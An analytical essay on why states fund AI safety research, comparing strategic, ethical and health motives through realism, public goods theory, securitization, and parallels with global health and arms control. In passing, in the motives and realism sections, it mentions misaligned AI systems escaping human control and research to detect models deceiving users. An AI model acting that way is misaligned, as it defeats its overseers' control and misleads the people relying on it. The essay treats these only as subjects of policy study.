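# Why states fund AI safety research: strategic interest, ethics and health

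## What states fund as AI safety research, and how motives can be inferred

AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Public programmes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies and charities pay for some of this work, and since 2023 several governments have too. Their ministers have justified the spending by citing national security, economic growth, people's health and the good of humanity, sometimes all in one announcement. It is hard to establish which of these reasons decides how much a state spends, because a government that cares only about its own security could spend the same amount as one that cares about everyone's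 welfare.

Experts define "AI safety" differently. Those who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches. But some used safety to mean only that a system works reliably, while others included deepfakes and biased decisions. A commentary from ORF Middle East treats unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate attack or exploitation as a security problem. The same publicly funded institutes study both, examining whether a criminal could misuse a model and whether the model might act outside its operators' control.

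### What the money buys

Government institutes that test models are the most visible form of public spending on AI safety. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that these two and Japan's institute were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They could test a model and report a danger but could not forbid its release. The institutes mainly carry out safety evaluations, in which staff give a model a range of tasks to learn how it behaves and how much it could assist cyber, chemical or biological misuse. *Domestic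 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected them also to measure a model's autonomy, long-range planning and usefulness for machine-learning research.

Research grants pay people outside government. On its page for *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute offered up to £1 million for work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Applications have closed, and the institute thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to make other academic grants. Its list of *Our priority research areas* reduces the field to two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The wording doesn't make clear whether "our" means Britain's or everyone's. The official grant notice for *The Alignment Project* lists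 both public and private funders, with the British and Canadian institutes alongside Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic bodies.

Some public money funds knowledge for general use. According to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, UK AISI published the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, with support from more than 30 nations and international organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises it as covering malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks such as those to the labour market. Because anyone can read the report, it is close to a global public good, meaning something that benefits people in many countries, that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using.

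Araujo and colleagues identified research, standards and cooperation as the three core functions of the early institutes. Standards work means agreeing on how to measure a hazard and what counts as an adequate test. A state whose methods others adopt also gains influence over a market, whatever its reasons for starting the work.

Defence ministries fund research on the reliability and security of military AI, but the label "safety" may mislead here. Khlaaf (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argues that AI laboratories and "AI safety" organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives, which lower the threshold for military use of AI and speed its adoption. If Khlaaf is right, some defence spending labelled as safety funds faster deployment. Counting it as safety funding would overstate a government's concern for safety, whatever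 the motive for that concern.

### Three motives, and why they overlap

Strategic interest is a state's concern for its own security, wealth, influence or standing. A government acts on it when it tests frontier models because a hostile state might use them to attack its power grid, or because a respected institute gives it influence abroad. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, gave the second reason in *Budget Bytes* (2026), welcoming new funding for UK AISI as a source of influence and of credibility "on the global stage".

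An ethical motive is concern for people's welfare or rights for their own sake, including those of people abroad and in the future. Research on bias in AI decisions has an ethical motive if the state funds it because biased decisions are unfair to the people affected. A health motive is the desire to prevent injury, illness or death, whether or not a rival state is involved. For example, a state might fund tests of whether a medical AI tool correctly identifies the symptoms of a disease.

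Strategic, ethical and health motives are easy to distinguish in theory but much harder to distinguish in a budget. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, along with further money for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. If AI makes it easier to engineer a pathogen, preventing an attack both protects the state and prevents illness. Surveillance can also detect natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. A defence minister and a health minister could therefore both want the whole package, as could someone who cared mainly about people in other countries, since pathogens cross borders.

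International relations theory conventionally ranks such reasons. As Labonté and Gagnon (2010) explain in *Framing health and foreign policy*, security and economic matters rank highest, as "high politics", while development, rights and humanitarian matters rank lower, as "low politics". Arguments from high politics are assumed to lead to decisions more often. AI safety research can belong to either category, depending on how someone presents it.

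A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem and which remedies fit it. The communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. Framing can also draw attention away from other aspects. For example, if a chatbot that explains how to culture a dangerous microbe is presented as a weapon, the remedy looks like secret testing by people with security clearances, but if it is presented as a defective product, the remedy looks more like a recall.

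Securitization is the further process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, whether or not it endangers the state's survival. Scholars call this macrosecuritization when the thing to protect is humanity as a whole, as in warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Both differ from threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, because the threat people accept can be real. Security vocabulary does not always lead to exceptional measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI securitization in the United States, the European Union and China, found that American governance turned abstract threats into technical problems for separate sectors to manage through fairly ordinary administration.

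### Four signs of motive

Researchers cannot observe a state's motives directly, so they infer them from the reasons officials give, where the money goes, when funding rises or falls, and what the government keeps funding when two motives conflict.

Officials' stated reasons are the easiest evidence of motive to collect, but alone they prove little. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers justified one package by growth, national security, the protection of people from biological threats and British leadership, and the security minister added the "benefit of humankind". That text could be cited as evidence for any motive. Speakers also fit their reasons to their listeners. Labonté and Gagnon quote a Norwegian foreign minister who wanted to present health spending as an investment and to "speak a language that people with power really understand".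 He may have cared about health for its own sake and used economic arguments because they were effective. Governments can also state aims without funding them. The foreign policy on health that the Swiss government adopted in 2006 promised a credible contribution to global partnership, but the government planned no additional money or staff to carry it out.

*Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007) advises researchers to leave aside "unanswerable questions about actors' motives" and to study what actors say, in what contexts and to which audiences. That seems right for speeches, since a speech is decent evidence of which argument the speaker expects to succeed. But spending provides other evidence, and it would be odd to ignore it.

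How a state allocates its funding is one clue to its motives. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* (Feldbaum and Michaud, 2010) treats funding as a crude measure of how strongly a health issue affects the interests of powerful states. After 2001, wealthy countries spent many billions of dollars on defence against biological attack, although bioterrorism had killed very few people compared with natural disease. This mismatch suggests a motive other than health but does not prove one, because a planner who cared only about health would also count the risk of a future attack that might kill millions. Motives are even harder to infer from AI safety budgets, because the gravest harms that safety researchers study have not occurred and there is no death toll to compare with the spending. Allocation can still show narrower priorities, such as whether a government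 funds work on hostile attackers and neglects work on unfair decisions.

The timing of funding can suggest its cause. Britain outlined its extra money for UK AISI on 24 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement alongside security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a scare two days earlier, when governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The scare probably did not prompt the funding, because techUK had already asked for more UK AISI funding in its submission before the Budget, and two days is very little time to design a spending package. The earlier incidents are a more plausible influence. Even so, such incidents alarm both people who worry about hostile states and people who worry about hospitals, so the timing does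 not show which concern motivated the funding.

The best evidence of a government's motives is what it keeps when two of them conflict. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. When security, health and ethics are all reasons to build a biosecurity laboratory, a government with any of those motives would probably build it, so an observer learns almost nothing from the laboratory about which one was at work. When the motives favour different choices, the government has to give something up, and the explanations predict different behaviour.

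Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how a state's sacrifices can reveal its motives. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, observe that states often make moral efforts that require little of them, such as disaster relief, but almost never pursue moral goals at significant expense to national income, lives or security. Britain did so for sixty years. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The British War on Slavery* (2025), describes naval patrols that used up ships, men and funds, brought no direct economic benefit and continued through major wars. It also reports Gwee and Tan's finding that principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant factor behind support for keeping the patrols when Parliament voted on ending them. Paying for the patrols year after year, despite repeated chances to stop, is much stronger evidence of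 an ethical motive than a speech against slavery would have been.

Before we can infer from a state's choice how it ranks its motives, we have to establish that those motives conflicted, which can be unclear. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing influenza samples with the World Health Organization because laboratories were using them to develop patented drugs that Indonesia could not afford. Richer states wanted the samples for early warning of a pandemic, but in the negotiations they held on to patent rights over any resulting vaccines. Labonté and Gagnon read this as economic interest obstructing a global public good. A defender of patents would answer that they finance the research that produces vaccines, so a state motivated by health would also have reason to support them. Labonté and Gagnon consider the evidence for that defence weak, at least for neglected diseases. Even when motives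 do conflict, a choice shows how a state ranks them only for the sacrifice it actually made. We cannot infer from the patrols whether Britain would have risked defeat in a war for the same cause.

For AI, a revealing case would be a test result that could help every developer fix a weakness, foreign rivals included. A government moved mainly by human welfare would lean towards sharing it, and one moved mainly by strategic advantage might keep it. (If publication would also help attackers, the case is spoiled, since both governments then have a reason for secrecy.)

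It is also easy to confuse an official's own motive with the argument that wins the budget. DIGIT quoted Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, on misaligned systems that could escape human control "with profound global implications". When the Chancellor, John Healey, announced new money for the institute in the 2026 Budget, he called national security "the first duty of any government", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Both men may have meant what they said. A researcher can join an institute out of concern for humanity while the Treasury funds it as national defence, and the Treasury's reason is the better guide to what will happen if the two reasons conflict.

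The same split appears in PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS abroad. *Global health diplomacy* counts George W. Bush's personal commitment among the forces that brought health into foreign policy. Feldbaum and Michaud point out that he announced PEPFAR in the 2003 speech that made the case for invading Iraq, to show a softer side of American policy. Bush may have created the programme out of sincere concern and still chosen when to announce it for strategic reasons.

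### Global health as a comparison

Researchers have been trying to infer states' motives in health for longer than in AI. Global health diplomacy is the negotiation and advocacy by which governments and others place health in foreign policy, and researchers who study it have argued about motive from the start. *Globalisation, health and foreign policy* (Owen and Roberts, 2005) reports a 2004 lecture in which the legal scholar David Fidler asked whether foreign policy was changing for the benefit of health or health for the benefit of foreign policy. He concluded that the influence ran mainly from foreign policy to health. Health researchers also have a measure of need, which AI lacks, because they can compare spending on a disease with the illness and death it causes. They also look beyond official statements. For instance, *Past Fame, Present Frames and Future Flagship* (Labonté, Runnels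 and Gagnon, 2012) draws on both Canadian policy statements and interviews with people who knew how health policy and foreign policy were connected.

Motives are harder to infer from AI safety funding than from health aid. Health aid mostly benefits people abroad, so a researcher can separate the donor's interest from the recipient's need and see which better explains where the money goes. *‘It’s far too complicated’* reports that interviewees described health security funding in terms of the donor's interest, as money for diseases that might spread from poorer countries to richer ones. AI safety research protects the funding state's own population along with everyone else's. Even an entirely selfish government would have good reason to pay for some of it, so a large AI safety budget is weaker evidence of an ethical motive than an equally large budget for health aid.

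The other difference is that a few private companies build frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected the institutes to test models from only four of them during 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Companies are powerful in health policy too, as the quarrel over influenza patents shows, but drug makers do not cause the diseases they treat. In AI, the same firms create the hazard and help to fund research on it; OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's biosecurity work. Their interests can therefore shape what a public programme examines, whatever its government's motive. Because most of these firms have their headquarters in the United States, a test that delays a release also costs that country more than it costs Britain, so equal strictness in the two countries would not be equal evidence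 about their motives.

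## What theories of state behaviour predict

Realists expect governments to fund AI safety research for their own security and power. Public goods theorists expect them to spend too little on it because other countries share the benefits. Some scholars think moral campaigns can change budgets, while others emphasise the timing of domestic politics. All four accounts can explain why a state funds some safety research. They differ more on which research it funds, whether it shares the results and when it stops paying.

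### Realism and relative power

Realism is the view that states put their own survival first because no higher authority will protect them. Security scholars long assumed much of this. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* recounts that until the 1980s they equated security with the military and diplomatic dealings that states used to survive in an anarchic international system, one with no government above the states. Realists also expect states to care about relative power, because a rival that gains strength now may be dangerous later. A government might therefore reject an agreement that would make it richer if its rival would gain even more.

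A realist would expect governments to fund safety research first on dangers that an enemy could exploit, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments would share the results with allies but not rivals. Spending would rise when a rival's models improved, and research on unfair decisions or on harm to people abroad would get little funding. Governments would also hesitate to fund tests that delayed their own companies' products unless foreign companies faced similar delays. Global health offers some support for this view, since Feldbaum and Michaud conclude that foreign policy priorities often determine which health issues receive funding.

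Realism makes a less definite prediction about research on loss of control, because an AI system that escapes its operators could harm the country that built it. A selfish government may even have reason to give the results of such research to a rival, if an accident in the rival's laboratories could spread across borders. A government that thinks such accidents unlikely would worry more about falling behind. Two governments with the same selfish motive could therefore spend very different amounts because they disagree about the technology.

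Spending on safety can also alarm other states. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which one state takes precautions, others can't tell whether it means to defend itself or attack, and they respond with precautions of their own, which leaves every state less secure. AI testing seems especially prone to this. A government laboratory that measures how well a model finds software flaws also learns how to use the model for attacks. A foreign government that sees the laboratory's budget grow may not know which purpose the money serves.

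### Paying for a shared benefit

Every government would benefit from a published method of detecting when a model deceives its users, but each would prefer another government to pay for it. Public goods theory therefore predicts that states will together spend less on such research than it is worth to them. Labonté and Gagnon sort the arguments for health in foreign policy into six frames, one of which is global public goods.

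A simple formula shows how self-interest and concern for others can lead to the same decision. A state funds a project when

sB + p + a(1 − s)B > c

Here B is the project's benefit to the whole world, s is the share of B that reaches the state's own people, and c is the cost. The private gain, p, is anything the state gets that other states don't, such as influence over technical standards. The weight a is how much the government values a unit of benefit to people in other countries compared with the same benefit to its own people. It is 0 for a government that doesn't care about people in other countries and 1 for a government that values everyone equally.

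Suppose a project would cost £10 million and produce benefits worth £100 million, 5% of which would go to the state considering it. Then, with money in millions of pounds, B = 100, c = 10 and s = 0.05. The state's own share is worth 5, which is half the cost. A government with no concern for others therefore pays only if its private gain, p, exceeds 5. If it has no private gain, the weight it gives to benefits for others, a, must exceed about 0.053, so that 95a is greater than 5. A private gain of 2 and a weight of 0.04 are enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

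An observer who sees only the payment can't tell these governments apart. Even if the observer could rule out private gain, the payment would be evidence of only slight concern for others. A weight of 0.053 means the government values a pound of benefit to foreigners at a little over five pence.

If a state has a larger stake, with s = 0.25, its share is worth 25, so self-interest alone justifies the cost of 10. In this example, any state that receives more than a tenth of the benefit would pay out of self-interest. But if twenty states each received 5%, and none had a private gain or cared about the others, none would pay for the project, even though it is worth ten times its cost. Large spending by a country with a large stake is therefore poor evidence of an ethical motive. A smaller country's spending is harder to explain by its share of the benefit alone, but the country might be buying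 influence, which techUK gave as a reason for supporting UK AISI.

A government's choice reveals more about its motives when they conflict. Suppose publishing a result would make the 5% state lose an advantage worth 5, so p = −5. By the formula, a government that still publishes must have a weight above about 0.105, twice the earlier threshold.

The formula assumes that the project will not happen unless this state pays for it. If another state would fund it anyway, the first state gets its share of the benefit without paying, and so does everyone it cares about. The first state then has a reason to pay only if its private gain exceeds the whole cost. Two large states that would each fund the research alone may wait for each other, so a large stake does not guarantee spending.

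A realist would add a term for relative power, which the formula ignores. Suppose that two rivals each receive a quarter of the benefit, or 25, and that one of them must decide whether to pay a cost of 10. If it counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of 0.6 units to itself, its net benefit is 25 minus 15, which only equals the cost. If it counts the loss as any larger, it will refuse to pay. Realists and public goods theorists would then make opposite predictions about the same large state. But the realist adjustment makes more sense for some benefits than others. A government may resent research that makes its rival's weapons more reliable, but it has little reason to resent research that prevents the rival from causing a disaster that would affect both countries.

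B is also uncertain, and officials may estimate it differently from researchers. If a finance ministry thinks the project is worth 30 and not 100, even a state that gets a quarter of the benefit will expect only 7.5 and refuse to pay 10. Governments and scientists disagreed in this way about nuclear weapons. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), recounts that many leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy when the weapons were new, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapons and found them hard to give up. The summary calls this the Collingridge dilemma, in which society can't agree that a technology is dangerous until it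 has become hard to remove.

The same article argues that the people who rely on nuclear weapons get most of the benefits and leave much of the risk to other countries and later generations. A nuclear war is fairly unlikely in any one year, so each government can reasonably expect to leave office before one happens. The formula counts people not yet born among the others whose welfare matters only through a. A government with a low a would therefore underfund research on AI dangers it expects in thirty years, even if most of the victims would be its own citizens' grandchildren. It would have a much stronger self-interested reason to fund the research if it expected those dangers within its own term.

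### Moral movements and policy windows

In *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), David Lumsdaine argued that ethical concern can determine budgets. He argued that economic and political interests could not explain the foreign aid that rich democracies gave between 1949 and 1989. Countries that spent more on welfare at home tended to give more aid abroad. This pattern is hard to explain if aid was mainly a tool of power, but it makes sense if the same voters and parties cared about poverty in both places.

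The period Lumsdaine studied ended with the Cold War. Aid then fell as a share of donors' national income during the 1990s, which suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union had motivated some of the aid. But donors also had budget deficits to reduce, so the fall doesn't show that their moral concern was never real.

Joshua Busby's *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010) compares moral campaigns on debt relief, HIV/AIDS, climate change and the International Criminal Court to explain why some succeed and others fail. He argued that success depends on how much the campaign's demand would cost, how well its message fits the country's values, and whether it persuades the gatekeepers, the few officials who can block a policy. His account is more limited than Lumsdaine's because it accepts that widespread moral concern can change nothing when the cost is high or a finance minister objects.

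If these accounts apply to AI, safety budgets should grow where campaigners are well organised and have access to gatekeepers. Governments should also fund some work with little strategic value, such as research on harms to people in poorer countries, and keep funding it after rivalry eases. Inexpensive grants should be much easier to win than limits on a profitable industry. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing countries that face similar threats but have campaigns of different strength.

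A successful campaign doesn't show that a government has an ethical motive. A minister who cares only about winning the next election may fund research to please voters who care about people abroad. In the formula, the campaign has increased the minister's p and left the minister's a unchanged. The funding then depends on the voters' ethical concern, and the minister will stop it when they lose interest.

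The formula treats a state as one decision-maker, whereas the political scientist John Kingdon described American policymaking as three mostly independent streams. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), these are problems that attract officials' attention, proposals that specialists have prepared, and political conditions such as public mood and changes of government. A policy becomes likely when the three come together during a brief "policy window". People whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" prepare for these windows and connect their favoured proposal to whichever problem has just become urgent.

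The multiple streams model predicts that AI safety budgets will grow in sudden steps, often after an incident or an election, and that governments will fund existing proposals. Britain's extra money for UK AISI fits this pattern because techUK had already requested it, but ordinary lobbying before a Budget would explain it just as well.

*Global health diplomacy* applied Kingdon's model to the British government's 2008 global health strategy, using documents and interviews (with twenty informants across the whole study). It found that policy entrepreneurs who worked across health and international relations played a critical role. It also concluded that self-interest was the main reason for attention to global health in Britain, Norway and Switzerland, but not in Brazil. These findings are compatible because an entrepreneur can determine when a government acts and which proposal it adopts,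 while self-interest determines which arguments persuade it.

The weakness of Kingdon's model is that it can explain almost any decision afterwards. If a government funds safety research after an accident, the explanation is that a policy window opened. If it doesn't, the explanation is that one of the streams was missing. The model is most useful as a warning that the timing of funding may depend mainly on who had a proposal ready.

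### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitization most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) list the theory's parts: someone who presents an issue as a threat, the threat, the thing to protect, an audience, and measures that go beyond normal politics.

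Suppose an interior minister tells parliament that a hostile state could use a frontier model to shut down the country's power grid. The minister says the danger is too urgent for the usual procedures and asks for power to inspect companies' models in secret. In securitization theory, the minister is the "securitizing actor", the attack on the grid is the threat, and the nation to be protected is the "referent object". At this stage, the appeal is only a "securitizing move". Léonard and Kaunert explain in *Reconceptualizing audience securitization theory* that an issue becomes securitized once the audience accepts the move. Here, that happens if parliament agrees that the threat justifies secret inspections. If members treat the speech as a request for money and ask what the money would achieve, the issue remains part of normal politics.

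*Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) lists three facilitating conditions for getting an issue accepted as a security threat: the form of the claim, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. An intelligence chief who warns of foreign hackers has an official position and can point to many earlier attacks. An academic who warns that a model might escape human control has neither advantage. Securitization theory therefore suggests that governments would accept misuse by enemies as a security threat more readily than loss of control, even if the evidence for both were equally good.

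Security language can also lead to milder policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded American texts on AI by separating arguments about threats from arguments about risks. Officials who describe a threat name an adversary and invoke survival to justify secrecy or unconstrained action. Those who describe a risk identify conditions that could cause harm and justify precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, officials weigh the issue against other uses of the money. Most AI safety research resembles a precaution against risk, and a government that funds it through its annual budget has taken no exceptional measure, even if ministers mention national security when they announce the funding.

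Securitization need not increase spending on safety. If the audience accepts that a rival's lead in AI threatens the nation, the exceptional measure may be a crash programme to build more capable models. Safety research might then get more money for protecting those models from theft but less time for testing them. Predicting what a government will fund therefore depends on knowing which threat its audience has accepted.

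McDonald thinks the theory is too narrow because it focuses on speeches by powerful people and neglects images and bureaucratic routines, which also shape what people regard as a threat. It also focuses on the moment when someone makes a claim, and explains little about slower changes or why an audience finds one claim convincing and another not. Stritzel (2007) also finds internal tensions in the theory and considers it often too vague. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to predict budgets. A grants committee that gradually moves money from fairness to cybersecurity may change policy more than any speech, but a researcher who studied only speeches would miss it.

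### Sears on great-power rivalry

Macrosecuritization is harder to achieve because humanity has no parliament or treasury to act as the audience. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups because they can easily portray each other as threats, and because it is difficult to find an audience for threats to anything larger.

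The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. This was the subject of his doctoral thesis, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). According to the thesis abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, no world authority can act for humanity's security, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They choose between two accounts of the danger: either the technology threatens humanity and states must restrain it together, or a rival threatens the nation and the nation must become stronger.

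Rivalry favours the national account because restraint is risky when others may not reciprocate. A government that stops developing a weapon may lose a war to a rival that continues. This risk leads the government to continue, which gives the rival the same reason to do so. Leaders on both sides can believe that the weapon endangers humanity and still build it because they fear the other side more. In the formula, each government counts the rival's gain as its own loss, and that loss outweighs its share of the common benefit.

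Sears proposed that three variables determine which account prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is among states. The second is the power and interests of the people within each country who promote either account, such as scientists and military officials. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. He examined these variables in the attempt to place atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

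Some later events fit his argument. PIR Center's *Times We Do Not Choose* observes that COVID-19, though described as a danger to the whole species, gave countries new grounds for suspicion and accusation instead of bringing them closer together. But rivalry isn't the only possible explanation for such failures. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, emphasises the great powers' strategic cultures, which supply intellectual reasons for nuclear deterrence and obscure the alternative. On that view, habits of thought could prevent cooperation even after a particular rivalry had eased.

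Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government may treat AI as a threat to both the nation and humanity, although competition between states can undermine the coordination that the global threat requires. A state could fund research on loss of control while also trying to build the most capable models before its rival does. Under Sears's theory, we would expect the state to put beating its rival first when the two aims conflict.

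### Biological weapons as a test

The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test of Sears's explanation because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it during the Cold War. Paxton and Yassif note in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that it has prohibited the development and use of biological weapons since 1975. Great-power rivalry alone does not prevent agreement. Sears could reply that his theory allows for the agreement because the balance of power was more stable around 1970, when both countries had large nuclear arsenals, than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

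A simpler explanation is that states had less to give up in the negotiation that succeeded than in the one that failed. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers doubted that they added much to a country with nuclear weapons. If they were right, the United States gave up little by accepting the ban, and its leaders could have accepted it without believing that humanity was in danger. Atomic weapons were much more valuable to the states that wanted them. That difference may have mattered as much to the outcomes as the way leaders described the threat.

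The convention was also only a partial success. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether it should count as a success at all, since the Soviet Union broke it by launching the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections to catch this, so Soviet leaders could sign a promise to protect humanity while secretly pursuing an advantage, as a realist would have feared.

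Belfield suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of cooperation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, although many military planners wanted those defences. This was a larger sacrifice than giving up weapons of doubtful use. But self-interest explains much of this agreement too, because each side could save money if the other stopped building, and could check for large missile sites by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002.

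Scholars disagree about which cases count as successes. Sears included nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter among the dangers the great powers had come to agree on, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed. Part of the difficulty is that Sears explains success by agreement among the great powers, which is also a large part of what success consists of. To test the explanation properly, a researcher would have to measure the three variables before the negotiations and predict the result from them.

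The weapons cases support a narrower claim, that rivals cooperate when they lose little by restraint or when they can check on each other. Two rivals could jointly fund research on stopping terrorists from using AI models to design pathogens, because neither would lose much military advantage. An agreement to limit the most capable models would require both to give up far more, and each would need a reliable way to detect cheating. Research on detection would be useful to both sides even if neither trusted the other, so a government could fund it out of self-interest or concern for humanity.

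## What governments said about health in foreign policy

During the 2000s, several governments published documents explaining why their foreign policy should deal with health in other countries. As with AI safety, they gave security, economic and moral reasons together. Labonté and Gagnon examined nine of these documents to find out which arguments governments had used to give global health a larger place in foreign policy, and how those arguments affected the prospects for global health equity. By greater equity they meant smaller inequalities in the resources people need to make choices about their health, not equal health.

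The documents date from 2003 to 2009 and differ in authority. Sweden's *Shared Responsibility* (2003) was legislation that required an annual report to parliament on how all foreign policies served global development. Switzerland's 2006 text was an agreement between two federal departments. Three British texts date from 2008: the health strategy *Health is Global*, the Foreign Office's objectives and the country's first national security strategy. In the Oslo Declaration of 2007, the foreign ministers of Norway, France, Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand called for more attention to health in foreign policy. The other three documents were reports without the force of policy. An all-party Norwegian commission wrote one on whether the country's policies helped poor countries. The Swedish foreign ministry issued another, written by an international task force on global public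 goods. The third was a World Health Organization (WHO) draft on six countries' experience of health diplomacy.

### Six kinds of argument

Labonté and Gagnon sorted the arguments into six frames: security, development, global public goods, trade, human rights and ethics. Security and development came up most often.

Fear of pandemics was the most common security argument. The British government listed pandemics in its national security strategy alongside terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, failed states and international crime. Britain and Thailand both said their work on global health policy began because of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2003. Some governments also argued that disease abroad could lead to conflict, but the evidence was mixed for civil conflict and weak for wars between states.

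The development frame covered different motives. Some governments described health aid as an investment that would bring economic returns or serve strategic aims, an approach that would direct money to places where the donor had interests. In the Oslo Declaration, ministers rejected this approach and said aid should reflect recipients' needs. A government that uses a low-politics argument may therefore still have a strategic motive.

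Few of the documents used the term "global public good", but all mentioned things that fit it. A common example was the International Health Regulations, under which countries must report health emergencies that could spread across borders. The Swiss government justified ratifying them by citing the health interests of its own population, while the British government described them as a framework for the world's collective defence. Labonté and Gagnon pointed out that many of the countries where a pandemic is most likely to start can't afford to prepare for one. Yet very little health aid went to sanitation, disease surveillance and similar public health measures.

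Trade produced more obvious conflicts. The British government wanted to sell health services and products in India, China and Brazil. It had also promised to strengthen public health systems in poorer countries and had acknowledged that private health care can drive patients into poverty.

All the documents affirmed human rights. The French government, for example, cited its work with UNAIDS, the United Nations' AIDS programme, to end travel restrictions on people with HIV. But only the Swedish and Norwegian texts contained much about the treaties that give states specific obligations. A legal right to health can also have unwanted effects. In Brazil, where courts enforce it for individuals, drug companies have profited from judgments that order the public health system to provide expensive medicines, perhaps leaving less money for basic care for the poor.

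Explicit ethical arguments were less common. The Swedish government based its solidarity with poor and oppressed people on the conviction that everyone has a right to live in dignity. The Norwegian commission made the clearest call for a state to sacrifice its own interests. It asked Norway to give up some of the privileges that rich countries enjoy, even though this could be painful where national interests were at stake. Labonté and Gagnon suggest that the commission could be so direct because it only advised the government.

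### Which arguments prevailed

Labonté and Gagnon concluded that most states still based their decisions mainly on national security and economic interest, even when they had adopted health as a foreign policy goal. Governments talked about development, human rights and ethics, but these did not seem to dominate their decisions. For example, France had appointed special ambassadors for only two health issues, HIV/AIDS and pandemic influenza, both of which attracted a lot of funding relative to the illness they caused. The Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2015, left out chronic diseases. By 2009, donors had paid out less than 10% of what they had pledged to help developing countries cope with climate change.

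In 2007, for example, Indonesia stopped sharing influenza samples with the WHO. This collaboration was voluntary, whereas binding trade treaties protected the drug companies' patents. The WHO agreed to revise the terms on which laboratories received the samples, but negotiators could not reconcile the patent claims with developing countries' demand for a share of the benefits. The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 did not end the deadlock, even though people at first feared that the virus would be very dangerous. Thai officials defended a proposal to bar companies and research institutes from patenting products made from shared samples.

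Indonesia was also acting in its own interest. It withheld samples to get affordable medicines for its own people, which weakened early warning for everyone, including other poor countries. In May 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which combined virus sharing with manufacturers' contributions of money and products such as vaccines. Labonté and Gagnon had been too pessimistic in predicting that private economic interests would almost certainly obstruct the public good. Patent interests helped delay an agreement for four years but did not prevent one.

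Labonté and Gagnon also acknowledged that self-interest could not explain everything. One exception was the push for more aid to mothers and children. Norway emphasised the goals of reducing child mortality by two-thirds and maternal mortality by three-quarters. Meeting them was unlikely to bring rich countries new markets or protection from pandemics in the short term. The other exception was the growth of aid through multilateral bodies, which ties the money less closely to each donor's strategic interests. Aid to mothers and children seems the better evidence of an ethical motive, because a government might use a multilateral body simply to save on administration. But a government could also fund maternal health to improve its reputation.

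### Revolution, remediation or regression

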